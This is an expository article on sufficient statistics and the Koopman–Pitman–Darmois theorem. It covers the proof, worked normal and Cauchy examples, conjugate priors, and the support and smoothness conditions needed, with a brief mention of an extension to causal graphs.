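# Low-Dimensional Sufficient Statistics: The Koopman–Pitman–Darmois Theorem and Its Generalization to Causal Graphs

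## What a sufficient statistic is and when it is small

In statistics, a sufficient statistic is a summary of a data set that retains all the information in the data about some unknown quantity. Suppose a surveyor measures a length a thousand times, with errors that follow a bell curve of known width. The average of the readings is then a sufficient statistic, because a colleague who has it would learn nothing more about the length from the individual readings. Ronald Fisher named the idea in 1922. In the mid-1930s Bernard Koopman, Edwin Pitman and Georges Darmois separately found that, with some exceptions, a sufficient statistic can stay the same size as the amount of independent data grows only if the data come from a special class of distributions, the exponential families. John Wentworth's *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois* (2021) extends their theorem to data whose parts influence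 one another through a sparse network of causes.

### Models, likelihoods and posteriors

Both theorems concern parametric models. A parametric model is a family of probability distributions that differ only in the values of a few numbers, the parameters, which together go by the letter θ. The normal distribution (the bell curve) has two, its centre μ and its width σ:

p(x | μ, σ) = exp(−(x − μ)² / 2σ²) / (σ√(2π))

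For a quantity that can take any value on a scale, p is a density, so the probability that the quantity falls in a narrow interval is approximately p times the interval's width. When the observations are independent and follow the same distribution, the density of the whole sample is the product of the densities of the individual observations.

With θ fixed, that product gives the probability of each possible sample. When the sample is fixed and θ varies, the product is called the likelihood, a word that Fisher (1922) proposed for this use in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*. Likelihoods need not add up to one over the values of θ, and only their ratios matter. A likelihood ratio of 9 between two values of θ means that the first would produce the observed data nine times as often as the second.

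To turn this into a probability for θ itself, we need a prior, the probabilities we assign to the values of θ before seeing the data. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the result to add up to one, which gives the posterior. For example, if we start at even odds between two values and the likelihood ratio is 9 in favor of the first, the first has a posterior probability of 90 per cent.

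Fisher rejected that last step. He thought the choice of prior was arbitrary, because a prior that is flat for a parameter on one scale is no longer flat on another. So sufficiency has two definitions, Fisher's, which uses no prior, and a Bayesian one. They agree for ordinary models with finitely many parameters.

### Two definitions of sufficiency

A statistic is any function T(x) of the data x, such as an average, a maximum or a sorted list. By Fisher's definition, T is sufficient for a parameter θ if the distribution of the data, given the value of T, does not depend on θ. For example, if a coin of unknown bias lands heads twice in three tosses, the orders HHT, HTH and THH each have probability one third, whatever the bias. The order therefore gives no further information about the bias, and the number of heads is sufficient.

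The same thing happens with the normal distribution. The sample {1, 2, 3, 6} has sum 12 and sum of squares 50, and many other samples have the same totals, including {0, 3, 4, 5}. Plotted as points in four-dimensional space, the samples with these totals form a sphere of radius √14 around (3, 3, 3, 3), and the normal density has the same value all over it. Given the totals, every point on the sphere is therefore equally likely, whatever μ and σ are. Someone who lost the data but kept the two totals could pick a random point on the sphere as a replacement sample, and it would be as good as the original for learning about μ and σ.

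Under the Bayesian definition, T is sufficient if replacing the data by T leaves the posterior unchanged. *Three Lectures on Probability and Statistics* (2016) requires this for every prior. The essay *KPD is a weak obstruction*, following the physicist E. T. Jaynes, points out that parts of the data that are irrelevant under one prior can matter under another. For example, if a prior allows only two values of θ, a single number, the likelihood ratio between them, is enough to determine the posterior in any model. That number is usually not enough if the prior allows a third value.

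Neither definition helps much in finding a sufficient statistic, and Fisher conceded as much about his own. The usual tool is the factorization theorem, which *Topics in Probability, Parametric Estimation and Stochastic Calculus* (2025) credits to Fisher and Jerzy Neyman. T is sufficient if and only if the density splits as

p(x | θ) = h(x) · k(T(x), θ)

where h does not involve θ. To see why the split is enough, put it into Bayes' rule. The factor h(x) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels, and the posterior depends on the data through T(x) alone. Dudley (2013), in *Sufficiency*, a set of lecture notes from MIT, gives this argument. The other direction is easy for discrete data. The probability of x is the probability of x given T(x), times the probability of T(x). If T is sufficient the first factor is free of θ, and it can serve as h.

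For n observations from a normal distribution, multiplying out the squares gives

p(x | μ, σ) = (σ√(2π))⁻ⁿ · exp(−(Σx² − 2μΣx + nμ²) / 2σ²)

For a fixed sample size, the normal likelihood depends on the data only through Σx and Σx². The samples {1, 2, 3, 6} and {0, 3, 4, 5} both have Σx = 12 and Σx² = 50, so the exponent is −(50 − 24μ + 4μ²)/2σ² for both. Any given prior on μ and σ therefore leads to the same posterior for both samples.

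Whether a statistic is sufficient depends on which parameters are unknown. If σ is known, the factor containing Σx² can move into h, and Σx is sufficient by itself. If σ is unknown, Dudley notes, the sample mean is still the maximum likelihood estimate of μ (the value that makes the likelihood greatest), but a confidence interval or a posterior for μ also needs Σx². A sufficient statistic must therefore contain enough information for these inferences as well as for the estimate. For both samples, the maximum likelihood estimates are 12/4 = 3 for μ and 50/4 − 3² = 3.5 for σ².

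### The same two samples under a Cauchy distribution

Fisher had an example of a well-behaved problem in which the mean is worthless. Fix a point at unit distance from a straight line and draw lines through the point at random angles. The places where they cross the first line follow a Cauchy distribution, with density

p(x | θ) = 1 / (π(1 + (x − θ)²))

where θ is the foot of the perpendicular. The curve looks like a bell with very heavy tails. The mean of 100 crossings has exactly the same distribution as one crossing, so averaging gains nothing, whereas the median of a large sample locates θ quite well.

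Under this model the totals 12 and 50 no longer determine the likelihood. The likelihood of a sample of four is 1/π⁴ divided by the product of the four terms 1 + (x − θ)², so a smaller product means a greater likelihood. For the normal, the likelihood increases as the sum of squared distances from the centre decreases.

| Centre | Normal: sum of squared distances, either sample | Cauchy: product for {1, 2, 3, 6} | Cauchy: product for {0, 3, 4, 5} |
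|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 3700 | 4420 |
| 2 | 18 | 68 | 500 |
| 3 | 14 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 18 | 500 | 68 |
| 6 | 50 | 4420 | 3700 |

The likelihood ratio of θ = 0 to θ = 3 is similar for the two samples, at 100/3700 for the first and 100/4420 for the second. With even prior odds between the two values, the posterior probability of θ = 0 is 2.6 per cent for the first sample and 2.2 per cent for the second. The samples differ much more when θ = 2 is compared with θ = 4. The first favours 2 by a factor of about 7.4, and the second favours 4 by the same factor. The samples are mirror images around 3. The first has a cluster at 1, 2 and 3 and an outlier at 6, while the second has a cluster at 3, 4 and 5 and an outlier at 0. Outliers are common under a Cauchy distribution, so the cluster is the better guide to the centre, but the two totals are the same whichever side of 3 the cluster is on.

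### Minimal sufficiency

A sufficient statistic always exists, because T(x) = x keeps all the data and so leaves the posterior unchanged. For independent draws from a single distribution, the sorted list is also sufficient. It discards only the order in which the data arrived, which doesn't affect the likelihood because the likelihood is a product and its factors can be multiplied in any order.

In *Completeness, Similar Regions, and Unbiased Estimation*, Lehmann and Scheffé (1950) looked for the sufficient statistic that reduces a problem as far as possible. They called a sufficient statistic minimal if it can be computed from every other sufficient statistic, ignoring events of probability zero. For a single observation x from a normal distribution with mean 0 and unknown variance, both x and |x| are sufficient, but x is not minimal because its sign cannot be recovered from |x|. A minimal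 statistic must also be sufficient itself. According to the web page *Sufficient Statistics*, maximum likelihood estimates can generally be computed from every sufficient statistic but are not always sufficient. For example, the maximum likelihood estimate of the centre of a Cauchy distribution is not sufficient.

Textbooks state that T is minimal sufficient if T(x) = T(y) exactly when the ratio p(x | θ)/p(y | θ) is the same for every θ. Cavalcante and Patriota (2026), in *Version-Robust Methods for Identifying Minimal Sufficient Statistics*, showed that this criterion is false as stated. Changing a density at a single point changes no probabilities. By changing the normal density at a different, suitably chosen point for each θ, they made the criterion identify the whole sample as minimal sufficient, even though Σx was sufficient. Comparing the ratio at only a countable list of θ values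 fixes the criterion for a statistic already known to be sufficient. The original criterion is safe with the usual smooth densities, and it gives the right answer for the two samples. Their likelihood ratio is 1 at every parameter value of the normal, but under the Cauchy it goes from 7.4 at θ = 2 to 0.14 at θ = 4.

The minimal sufficient statistic for a Cauchy sample is the entire sorted sample, so a million observations need a summary of a million numbers. *Minimal sufficiency and the Lehmann-Scheffé property* (2003) gives a short proof. As a function of θ, the likelihood is a constant divided by a polynomial, the product of the terms 1 + (x − θ)² over the observations x. Each term is zero when θ = x ± i, where i is the square root of −1. The polynomial for {1, 2, 3, 6} therefore has the eight roots 1 ± i, 2 ± i, 3 ± i and 6 ± i, and their real parts are the four observations. Every sufficient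 statistic determines the likelihood function up to a constant factor, and therefore every observation.

### Exponential families and summaries that stay small

For the normal distribution, by contrast, two numbers are sufficient whether there are four observations or a million. When a new reading of 7 arrives, one updates the sum from 12 to 19 and the sum of squares from 50 to 99, then discards the reading. The summary dimension, D, is the number of real components in a sufficient statistic that depends smoothly on the data. Without the smoothness requirement, one could interleave the digits of two numbers and count the result as one number. Keeping all the data makes D equal to the number of observations, so the question is whether D can stay fixed as that number grows.

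It can for every exponential family. These are the distributions with density

p(x | θ) = h(x) · exp(f(θ)·g(x)) / Z(θ)

Here f(θ) and g(x) are lists of equal length, the dot means "multiply matching entries and add", and Z(θ) is whatever makes the total probability one. Data and parameter meet only in that product. The normal fits, with

f = (μ/σ², −1/(2σ²)), g = (x, x²), h = 1, Z = σ√(2π) · exp(μ²/(2σ²))

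The entries of f are the natural parameters. Multiplying the densities of n independent observations adds their exponents, so g(x) becomes Σg(x), a list of the same length. Dudley (2013), in *Exponential families*, states as a theorem that these sums are sufficient and that their number does not depend on n. For the normal distribution, they are Σx and Σx². The logarithm of the Cauchy density contains −ln(1 + (x − θ)²), which no finite sum of products f(θ)·g(x) reproduces for all x and θ.

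Sufficiency is an exact property. The median of a Cauchy sample is not sufficient, although it estimates the centre well. A summary that loses only a small, bounded amount of information about the parameter is at best approximately sufficient.

### Data linked by a causal graph

Adding up exponents this way relies on independent observations, and measurements of one physical system are rarely independent. A causal graph, or Bayes net, describes how they depend on one another. It consists of variables connected by arrows, with no directed cycles, and each variable's distribution depends directly only on its parents, the variables with arrows into it.

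Picture two streams, A and B, that join to form a river C. The river feeds a lake D, and the lake drains through an outlet E. There are four arrows: A → C, B → C, C → D and D → E. If the letters stand for the rates of flow and the level of the lake, and θ for some unknown constant such as the rate of evaporation, the joint density is

p(a, b, c, d, e | θ) = p(a | θ) · p(b | θ) · p(c | a, b, θ) · p(d | c, θ) · p(e | d, θ)

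The Markov blanket of a variable consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. Given θ and the values in the blanket, the variable is independent of everything else in the graph. The blanket of the lake D is {C, E}. The blanket of the stream A is {C, B}. It includes B, even though no arrow joins the two streams, because B gives information about A once C is known. If C carries ten units of water and B supplies seven, A must supply about three.

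A graph is sparse when each variable interacts directly with only a few others. In *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois*, Wentworth describes this in physical terms: direct interactions are local, and distant parts affect each other only through what lies between. Independent observations are the extreme case, a graph with no arrows and empty blankets. The lecture notes *Bayesian Networks* use a looser test, requiring only that the number of edges be far below the square of the number of variables. A river system with 1,000 points, each flowing into one point downstream, has 999 of a possible 499,500 edges and passes this test. Adding a variable for regional rainfall, with an arrow into every point, brings the total to about 2,000 edges. The graph still passes, but the blanket of the rainfall variable contains every other variable.

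## The classical theorem and its proof

The classical theorem covers the graph with no arrows, in which the observations are independent and all follow the same distribution. Fisher came close to it, and Koopman, Pitman and Darmois reached it separately in 1935 and 1936.

### How the theorem arose

According to *Sufficient Statistics*, Fisher apparently first noticed sufficiency in 1920, in a paper comparing mean error and mean square error as measures of an observation's accuracy. In the 1922 paper that named the property, he claimed that maximum likelihood estimates are always sufficient, which is false for the Cauchy distribution. Führer's 2019 thesis on the original papers, *Exponentielle Familien, Suffizienz und das Theorem von Darmois-Koopman-Pitman*, finds that Fisher derived a property of maximum likelihood estimates from the factorization, when he needed to do the reverse.

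In 1934 Fisher asked what the likelihood must look like if a single estimate is sufficient. In modern notation, his answer was that each observation has density c(θ)·h(x)·exp(q(θ)·t(x)), which is an exponential family with one term in the exponent. Führer thinks Fisher attached no special importance to this form and moved on to other calculations, while Dudley credits him with the whole claim that a family must be exponential if it has a sufficient statistic with fewer components than there are observations.

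Darmois announced the result to the French Academy of Sciences on 8 April 1935, in a note of less than two pages. He wrote the density as exp(u(x)v(α) + r(x) + s(α)), gave a version for several parameters, and asserted that this form is necessary and sufficient for a distribution to allow what he called an exhaustive estimate. The note contains no proof, and Führer found none in Darmois's later publications, including a 1936 book that returns to the result.

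Robert, Chopin and Rousseau (2009), in *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited*, put Darmois about a year ahead of the other two. That is right for publication, but Koopman had sent his paper to the American Mathematical Society on 16 March 1935, three weeks before Darmois's announcement. Koopman (1936), in *On distributions admitting a sufficient statistic*, gave the first careful proof. He assumed that the density is never zero and is analytic (equal to a power series around each point), that the statistics are continuous, and that there are more observations than parameters. He concluded that, locally around each point, the density has exponential form with no more terms than there are parameters. He wrote out the proof only for two parameters and three observations, and he sketched the last of its three cases without the algebra.

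Pitman submitted his paper, *Sufficient Statistics and Intrinsic Accuracy*, in June 1936. He knew Fisher's work but not Darmois's or Koopman's papers. He gives a short derivation and says little about the conditions it needs, and Führer reports that later writers criticised its gaps. Darmois and Koopman both assumed one statistic per parameter, but Pitman allowed a single parameter to need several. For example, a normal distribution whose mean and standard deviation are both θ has one parameter, but its exponent contains both x/θ and −x²/2θ², so a sufficient statistic has to include both Σx and Σx².

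Dudley traces the modern form of the theorem to Evgenii Dynkin (1951) and Lawrence Brown (1964) for observations that are single numbers, and to Ole Barndorff-Nielsen and K. Pedersen (1968) for observations that are lists of numbers. The general proof below is the one Dudley takes from the 1968 paper, restricted to single numbers.

### The statement

Let x₁, …, xₙ be independent observations from a density p(x | θ), and suppose that three things hold:

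- Every density in the family is positive on the same open interval and zero outside it.
- Every density has a continuous derivative in x on that interval.
- For some sample size n, there is a sufficient statistic T(x₁, …, xₙ) that depends smoothly on the data and has D components, where D is less than n.

Then the densities form an exponential family with at most D terms in the exponent:

p(x | θ) = h(x) · exp(f₁(θ)g₁(x) + … + f_m(θ)g_m(x)) / Z(θ), with m ≤ D

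"Sufficient" here means that the factorization holds for every sample, without exceptions of probability zero.

The conditions place no restriction on θ, which can be a number, a list of numbers or just a label. This improves on the original papers. According to *A note on sufficient statistics and the exponential family* (1971), Koopman and Pitman both assumed that the density is differentiable in θ as well as in x. The first condition excludes the uniform distributions between 0 and θ, for which the largest observation is a sufficient statistic although the family is not exponential.

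The third condition needs to hold for only one sample size. If some smooth two-number summary is sufficient for three readings, the family is exponential with at most two terms, so two numbers are also sufficient for a million readings.

The sample size must exceed D, because the n readings themselves are always a sufficient statistic with n components. *Sampling From A Manifold* (2012) states the theorem for a sum of terms T(x) and requires sufficiency only for some n ≥ 2, which is not enough if T has two components. For example, if T(x) = (x, x²), the sum over two readings from a Cauchy distribution determines both readings apart from their order. The sum is therefore sufficient, yet the Cauchy family is not exponential.

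### A summary with one number

Choose a reference value θ₀. For every other value θ, define the log-likelihood ratio of a single observation:

φ_θ(x) = ln p(x | θ) − ln p(x | θ₀)

The likelihood of an independent sample is a product, so its logarithm is a sum, with one term for each observation. By the factorization theorem the density of the sample is h · k(T, θ), and h cancels when we take the ratio. What remains depends on the data only through T:

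φ_θ(x₁) + … + φ_θ(xₙ) = ζ_θ(T(x₁, …, xₙ))

Here ζ_θ(T) is short for ln k(T, θ) − ln k(T, θ₀). The rest of the proof uses only this equation.

Suppose that T is a single number and that there are two observations, x and y. Differentiating the equation with respect to each gives

φ_θ′(x) = ζ_θ′(T) · ∂T/∂x and φ_θ′(y) = ζ_θ′(T) · ∂T/∂y

The two slopes are in the ratio of ∂T/∂x to ∂T/∂y, which does not involve θ. So the ratio is the same for every parameter value. Let θ₁ be a value whose distribution differs from that of θ₀, and write φ₁ for its log-likelihood ratio. Then

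φ_θ′(x) · φ₁′(y) = φ_θ′(y) · φ₁′(x)

The function φ₁ cannot be constant. If it were, the densities for θ₁ and θ₀ would be proportional, and since both have total probability one they would be equal. So there is some y at which φ₁′(y) is not zero. Hold y at that point and divide by φ₁′(y). The result is φ_θ′(x) = c(θ) · φ₁′(x), where c(θ) does not depend on x. Integrating over x gives

φ_θ(x) = c(θ) · φ₁(x) + b(θ)

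and, once we undo the logarithm,

p(x | θ) = p(x | θ₀) · exp(c(θ) · φ₁(x)) · exp(b(θ))

This is an exponential family with h(x) = p(x | θ₀), g = φ₁, f = c and Z = exp(−b).

As a check, take the normal distribution with unknown mean μ and standard deviation 1, and let θ₀ = 0 and θ₁ = 1. Then φ₁(x) = x − ½, and for general μ, φ_μ(x) = μx − μ²/2 = μ(x − ½) + (μ − μ²)/2. So c(μ) = μ, and the sufficient statistic is Σ(x − ½), which is equivalent to Σx.

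Pitman's proof for this case first differentiates the sample's log-likelihood with respect to θ. The resulting slope depends on the data only through T. At one fixed value of θ the slope is a sum Σg(x), so he can take that sum as T. He then differentiates the slope with respect to a single observation x. The result depends only on x and θ, and it equals g′(x) times the rate at which the slope changes with T, so that rate also depends only on x and θ. The same is true for every other observation, so the rate depends on θ alone and the slope is a straight-line function of T. Integrating over θ gives the exponential form. The argument is quick, but it needs a density that is smooth in θ.

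### A summary with D numbers

For a statistic with D components, we take D + 1 observations. If the sample is larger, we hold the extra observations constant, which only adds constants to the sums. We then choose any D + 1 parameter values and arrange the slopes φ_θ′(x) in a square matrix, with one row for each parameter value and one column for each observation.

By the chain rule, each row of this matrix is a linear combination of the gradients of the D components of T, so the matrix has rank at most D. Since it is a square matrix with D + 1 rows, its determinant is zero for every sample.

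Three normal readings illustrate the same point geometrically. The samples of three with sum 12 and sum of squares 50, such as (3, 4, 5), form a circle. Since both totals are constant on the circle, so is the likelihood ratio between any two normal distributions.

This step has a gap, because the chain rule requires ζ_θ to be differentiable and the theorem does not assume that. Dudley closes it by contradiction. Suppose the determinant were nonzero at some sample. Then, by the inverse function theorem, any two different samples close to that one would differ in at least one of the D + 1 log-likelihood ratios. Those ratios are functions of T, so T would also differ between the two samples. But a continuous function from a region of D + 1 dimensions into D dimensions must send two different points to the same value.

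Next, induction on the number of functions shows that if the determinant is zero for every sample, some combination of the D + 1 functions φ_θ is constant.

1. With one function, the determinant is just its slope. The slope is zero everywhere, so the function is constant.
2. With m functions, consider the smaller determinant made from the first m − 1 functions and the first m − 1 observations. If it is zero for all observations, then some combination of those m − 1 functions is constant, by the previous round of the induction.
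3. Otherwise, hold the first m − 1 observations at values where the smaller determinant is not zero, and let the last observation x vary. Expanding the full determinant along its last column gives a₁φ₁′(x) + … + a_mφ_m′(x) = 0 for every x. The coefficients are constants, and a_m is not zero because it is the smaller determinant.
4. Integrating over x shows that a₁φ₁(x) + … + a_mφ_m(x) is constant.

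So among any D + 1 of the log-likelihood ratio functions, some combination is constant. It follows that a set of at most D of them, together with constants, is enough to build all the rest, however many values θ can take. Call the functions in this set g₁, …, g_m. Then

φ_θ(x) = f₁(θ)g₁(x) + … + f_m(θ)g_m(x) + c(θ)

Exponentiating and multiplying by p(x | θ₀) gives the form in the theorem, with h(x) = p(x | θ₀) and Z(θ) = exp(−c(θ)).

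Each g is the log-likelihood ratio for some parameter value, so its sum over the sample is a function of T, as Koopman also proved. We can compute the sums Σg from the statistic T, however strange T is.

### The converse

Conversely, if the densities have exponential form with m terms, the m components of Σg(x) are sufficient for every sample size n. This follows from the factorization theorem, since multiplying the densities adds their exponents. The argument requires no smoothness and also works for discrete distributions, with probabilities in place of densities.

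The number of terms may be larger than necessary. For instance, if one g is a combination of the others plus a constant, we can absorb its term into theirs. Dudley proves that removing all such redundancy always leaves the same number of terms, called the order of the family.

Together with the theorem, this gives the exact size of the smallest smooth sufficient statistic. For a family of order m and a sample of m or more, it has m components. If a smooth sufficient statistic had fewer, the theorem would imply that the family's order is less than m, which is a contradiction. For example, the normal distribution with unknown mean and variance has order 2. A single reading is itself a one-number sufficient statistic, but for two or more readings no smooth one-number statistic is sufficient.

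### Why the Cauchy rank keeps growing

For the Cauchy distribution the slope of the log-likelihood ratio is

φ_θ′(x) = 2(x − θ₀)/(1 + (x − θ₀)²) − 2(x − θ)/(1 + (x − θ)²)

The table gives these slopes for readings of 1, 2 and 3, with θ₀ = 3, alongside the slopes for a normal distribution with width 1.

| θ | Normal, x = 1 | Normal, x = 2 | Normal, x = 3 | Cauchy, x = 1 | Cauchy, x = 2 | Cauchy, x = 3 |
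|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | −3 | −3 | −1.8 | −1.8 | −0.6 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0.2 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 1 |

In the normal half, every row is a multiple of every other, so the rank is 1 and one number is enough. The Cauchy half has a nonzero determinant (2.3), so its rank is 3, and no smooth two-number summary of three Cauchy readings is sufficient.

The same thing happens at every sample size n. Choose n distinct parameter values, none equal to θ₀, and suppose that some linear combination of their functions φ_θ is constant. The derivative of the combination is then zero for all real x, and also for complex x, because the derivatives of the functions are ratios of polynomials. Near x = θ₁ + i, the derivative of the function for θ₁ grows without limit while the others stay finite, so the coefficient of that function must be zero. The same reasoning applies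 to the other coefficients.

Only the trivial combination is constant, so by the induction above, each new reading, paired with a new parameter value, can raise the rank of the matrix by one. The matrix therefore has rank n for some choice of n readings, and any smooth sufficient statistic for n Cauchy readings needs n components.

*Generalized Fisher-Darmois-Koopman-Pitman Theorem* (2022), a paper on power-law distributions, extends the theorem to the Student distributions, a heavy-tailed family that includes the Cauchy, by considering sufficiency for kinds of estimation other than maximum likelihood. This extension does not shorten the summary a Bayesian needs, because the posterior depends on the ordinary likelihood.

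### Bayesian updating and conjugate priors

For an exponential family, the posterior after n observations is proportional to

prior(θ) · exp(f(θ) · Σg(x)) / Z(θ)ⁿ

For an exponential family, someone who receives data one reading at a time needs to store only the sums Σg(x) and the count n to compute the posterior under any prior. Two people with separate samples can pool them by adding their sums and counts. Conversely, if a family meets the theorem's conditions on the densities and a smooth record of fixed length is enough to compute the posterior under every prior, the family is exponential.

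A short record of the data does not guarantee a simple posterior, because the prior can be an awkward function of θ. A conjugate prior solves that problem. It belongs to a set of distributions that updating never leaves, so the posterior has the same formula as the prior with different numbers in it. *Posteriors, conjugacy, and exponential families for completely random measures* (2014) credits Persi Diaconis and Donald Ylvisaker (1979) with the general recipe for exponential families. The prior copies the form of the likelihood:

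prior(θ) ∝ exp(n₀x₀ · f(θ)) / Z(θ)^n₀

where the sign ∝ means "proportional to". It behaves like the record of n₀ earlier observations for which g averaged x₀. *Bayesian Goodness of Fit Tests* (2018) gives the update. After N new observations, n₀ becomes n₀ + N, and x₀ becomes the average of the old x₀ and the new mean of g, with weights n₀ and N.

Suppose the number of calls to a switchboard in an hour follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, with an unknown average λ. The probability of x calls is λˣe^(−λ)/x!, so f = ln λ, g = x and Z = e^λ. A prior with n₀ = 2 and x₀ = 3 carries the same weight as two hours of data averaging three calls an hour. If the next four hours bring 5, 4, 6 and 5 calls, n₀ rises to 6, and both x₀ and the expected value of λ rise from 3 to (2 × 3 + 20)/6, or about 4.3. *Gibbs Sampling, Exponential Families and Orthogonal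 Polynomials* (2008) notes that this linear updating of the expected mean characterizes conjugate priors when the observations can take infinitely many values.

The theorem also limits which models can have conjugate priors with a fixed number of parameters. Suppose a model has such priors, they give positive weight to every θ, and the posterior's parameters depend smoothly on the data. Dividing the posterior by the prior gives the likelihood up to a factor that does not depend on θ, so the posterior's parameters are a sufficient statistic of fixed size. If the densities meet the theorem's conditions, the family must then be exponential. The positive weight is needed because a prior on only ten values of θ always gives a posterior on the same ten values, which nine numbers describe, even for the Cauchy model, which is not exponential.

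Harold Jeffreys included the theorem in *Theory of Probability*, first published in 1939, but omitted the condition that all the densities have the same support. Robert and colleagues were surprised that he did not use the theorem to construct conjugate priors. *Dr. Neurosymbolic* (2022) criticizes many textbooks for still underemphasizing the support condition when they use the theorem to explain conjugate priors.

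## The conditions the theorem needs and the cases that break it

### The range of possible values

The proof takes logarithms of likelihood ratios, so every density in the family has to be positive at the same points. This condition fails when a reading is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and an unknown limit θ, because the density is 1/θ below the limit and zero above it. The likelihood of n readings is then 1/θⁿ when θ exceeds the largest reading and zero otherwise, so the largest reading is sufficient at every sample size. The samples {1, 2, 3, 6} and {2, 4, 5, 6} both give a likelihood of 1/θ⁴ for θ above 6 and zero for θ below it.

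The uniform family is not exponential. An exponential is never zero, so a density of the form h(x)·exp(f(θ)·g(x))/Z(θ) is zero only where h(x) is zero, whatever θ is. But under the uniform model, a reading of 5 is possible if θ is 6 and impossible if θ is 4. Updating is still as easy as in an exponential family. A prior that is proportional to 1/θᵃ above some bound b and zero below it is conjugate, and the sample {1, 2, 3, 6} adds 4 to a and raises b to 6 if it was lower. Jeffreys stated the theorem without the condition on the support, and the uniform family is a counterexample to that version.

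Dynkin's *Necessary and sufficient statistics for a family of probability distributions* (1951) also treats families whose range depends on the parameter. According to *Paper Review*, a Korean commentary on the article, the families that allow a reduction are still nearly exponential, but their sufficient statistics include information about the range as well as the usual sums. For example, suppose a machine takes a fixed time α to start and then a random time with density exp(−t/σ)/σ. The total waiting time x has density exp(−(x − α)/σ)/σ above α. The sum of the readings, which comes from this exponential form, is sufficient together with the smallest reading, which is needed because the range starts at α.

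The common range also has to be a single interval. Dudley gives an example in which a reading falls between 0 and 1 with probability λ and otherwise between 2 and 3, and within each interval the density is proportional to exp(θx). The likelihood depends on the sum of the readings and on K, the number of readings in the upper interval, so this is an exponential family of order 2. But for two readings the sum alone is enough, because it determines K. K is 0 if the sum is below 2, 1 if it is between 2 and 4, and 2 if it is above 4.

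With three readings, a sum of 2.5 is ambiguous, since it could come from 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9 or from 2.1, 0.2 and 0.2. The single number Σx + 3nK removes this ambiguity. It determines both Σx and K, because the sum of n readings lies between 0 and 3n. It is also a smooth function of the data, because K changes only when a reading jumps across the gap. The smooth summary therefore has one component at every sample size, although the family has order 2.

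The theorem fails completely when the support consists of infinitely many separate intervals, such as (0, 1), (2, 3), (4, 5) and so on, and θ affects only which interval a reading lands in. With the intervals numbered from 0, a sample of three readings in intervals 2, 0 and 3 can be encoded as the single whole number 2² × 3⁰ × 5³ = 500, and factorizing 500 into primes recovers the list. This number is constant as long as each reading stays in its interval, so it is a smooth function of the sample. Every such family therefore has a smooth one-number sufficient statistic, whether or not the family is exponential.

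### Why dimension needs smoothness

On an unbroken interval, the theorem can fail if the statistic is not smooth. For example, interleaving the digits of 0.123 and 0.456 gives 0.142536, from which both numbers can be recovered. This method has a small flaw, because 0.0999… and 0.1000… are the same number with different digits, but Dudley cites a general theorem that avoids the problem. For any k and m, there is a one-to-one map from lists of k real numbers onto lists of m real numbers that is measurable (regular enough for probability theory) in both directions. Every model therefore has a measurable sufficient statistic with one component at every sample size.

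Continuity only partly rules out such encodings. Every continuous function from pairs of real numbers to single real numbers gives the same value to at least two different pairs. However, Denny (1964), in *A continuous real-valued function on E^n almost everywhere 1-1*, found a continuous function that is one-to-one outside a set of probability zero.

*Existence of continuous functions that are one-to-one almost everywhere* (Izzo, 2016) extended this to very general spaces, and its proof shows how the encoding works. The proof uses Cantor sets. A Cantor set is what remains after removing the middle third of an interval, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on forever. Izzo fills the space with separate Cantor sets, leaving out only a set of measure zero. Each can be mapped continuously and one-to-one into the line, however many dimensions the original space has, and he puts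 their images in separate places between 0 and 1. He then extends the map to the remaining points, using smaller and smaller corrections so that the limit is continuous.

Denny's function is a continuous one-number statistic that can identify a whole sample of Cauchy readings with probability one. This is why the theorem requires the factorization to hold for every sample, a property Dudley calls strong sufficiency. Denny's function lacks this property for the Cauchy family because it gives some samples with different likelihoods the same value.

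Another remedy is to put a stronger condition on the statistic. A function is locally Lipschitz if, near any point, its value changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance moved. Hipp (1974), in *Sufficient Statistics and Exponential Families*, proved that if a locally Lipschitz one-number statistic is sufficient for a sample of more than one observation, the family is exponential. He assumed that the distributions on the line have densities that are positive except on sets of length zero, but the densities need not be continuous. A locally Lipschitz function can't encode the sample in one number because it takes the same value along whole curves or surfaces of samples.

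### The rigorous versions

Dynkin used the rank of a family instead of the number of components in a sufficient statistic. He called a sufficient statistic trivial if the sample can be recovered from it, up to order, so a single number that interleaves the digits of the observations is trivial. The rank is the largest sample size up to which every sufficient statistic is trivial. For the normal distribution with unknown mean and variance, the rank is 2, because Σx and Σx² determine two readings but not three. Dynkin found that the rank equals the number of independent functions among the log-likelihood ratios, not counting constants, and that a family of finite rank r is exponential with r terms. His assumptions apply only to the densities, which must be positive, continuous and "piecewise smooth" on a common interval.

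That last condition was too weak. It required continuous derivatives only on a collection of open intervals that comes arbitrarily close to every point. At one step of the proof, a combination of log-likelihood ratios has zero slope on each interval, so it is constant on each. Dynkin inferred from continuity that the constant is the same throughout. According to *Paper Review*, Brown showed in 1964 that this does not follow. The Cantor function is a counterexample because it rises continuously from 0 to 1 but is flat on every middle third removed in constructing the Cantor set.

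Tan (1969), in *A Note on a Theorem of Dynkin on Necessary and Sufficient Statistics*, repaired the theorem by requiring the leftover points, those outside the intervals, to be countable, meaning they can be listed in a sequence. The combination then takes at most countably many values, one for each interval and one for each leftover point. A continuous function that is not constant takes every value between two different numbers, which is too many to list, so the combination must be constant.

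Dynkin's conclusion also holds only locally. His proof recovers the readings near some sample, but other samples may compress well. For example, the Laplace distribution, with density exp(−|x − θ|)/2, has infinite rank. Suppose we know that θ lies between −1 and 1. The log-likelihood ratio of θ to θ₀ for a reading x is |x − θ₀| − |x − θ|, which equals θ − θ₀ when x is above 1 and θ₀ − θ when x is below −1. So we can replace every reading above 1 by 1 and every reading below −1 by −1 without losing information about θ. The sorted list of clipped readings is a continuous minimal sufficient statistic, and it determines the original readings only if they all lie between −1 and 1.

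Denny (1969), in *Note on a Theorem of Dynkin on the Dimension of Sufficient Statistics*, proved more generally that when the densities are only Lipschitz, as the Laplace densities are, a continuous minimal sufficient statistic can differ from the sorted sample even if the family is not exponential. For exponential form, the summary must have fewer than n components across all samples, and the clipped list still has n.

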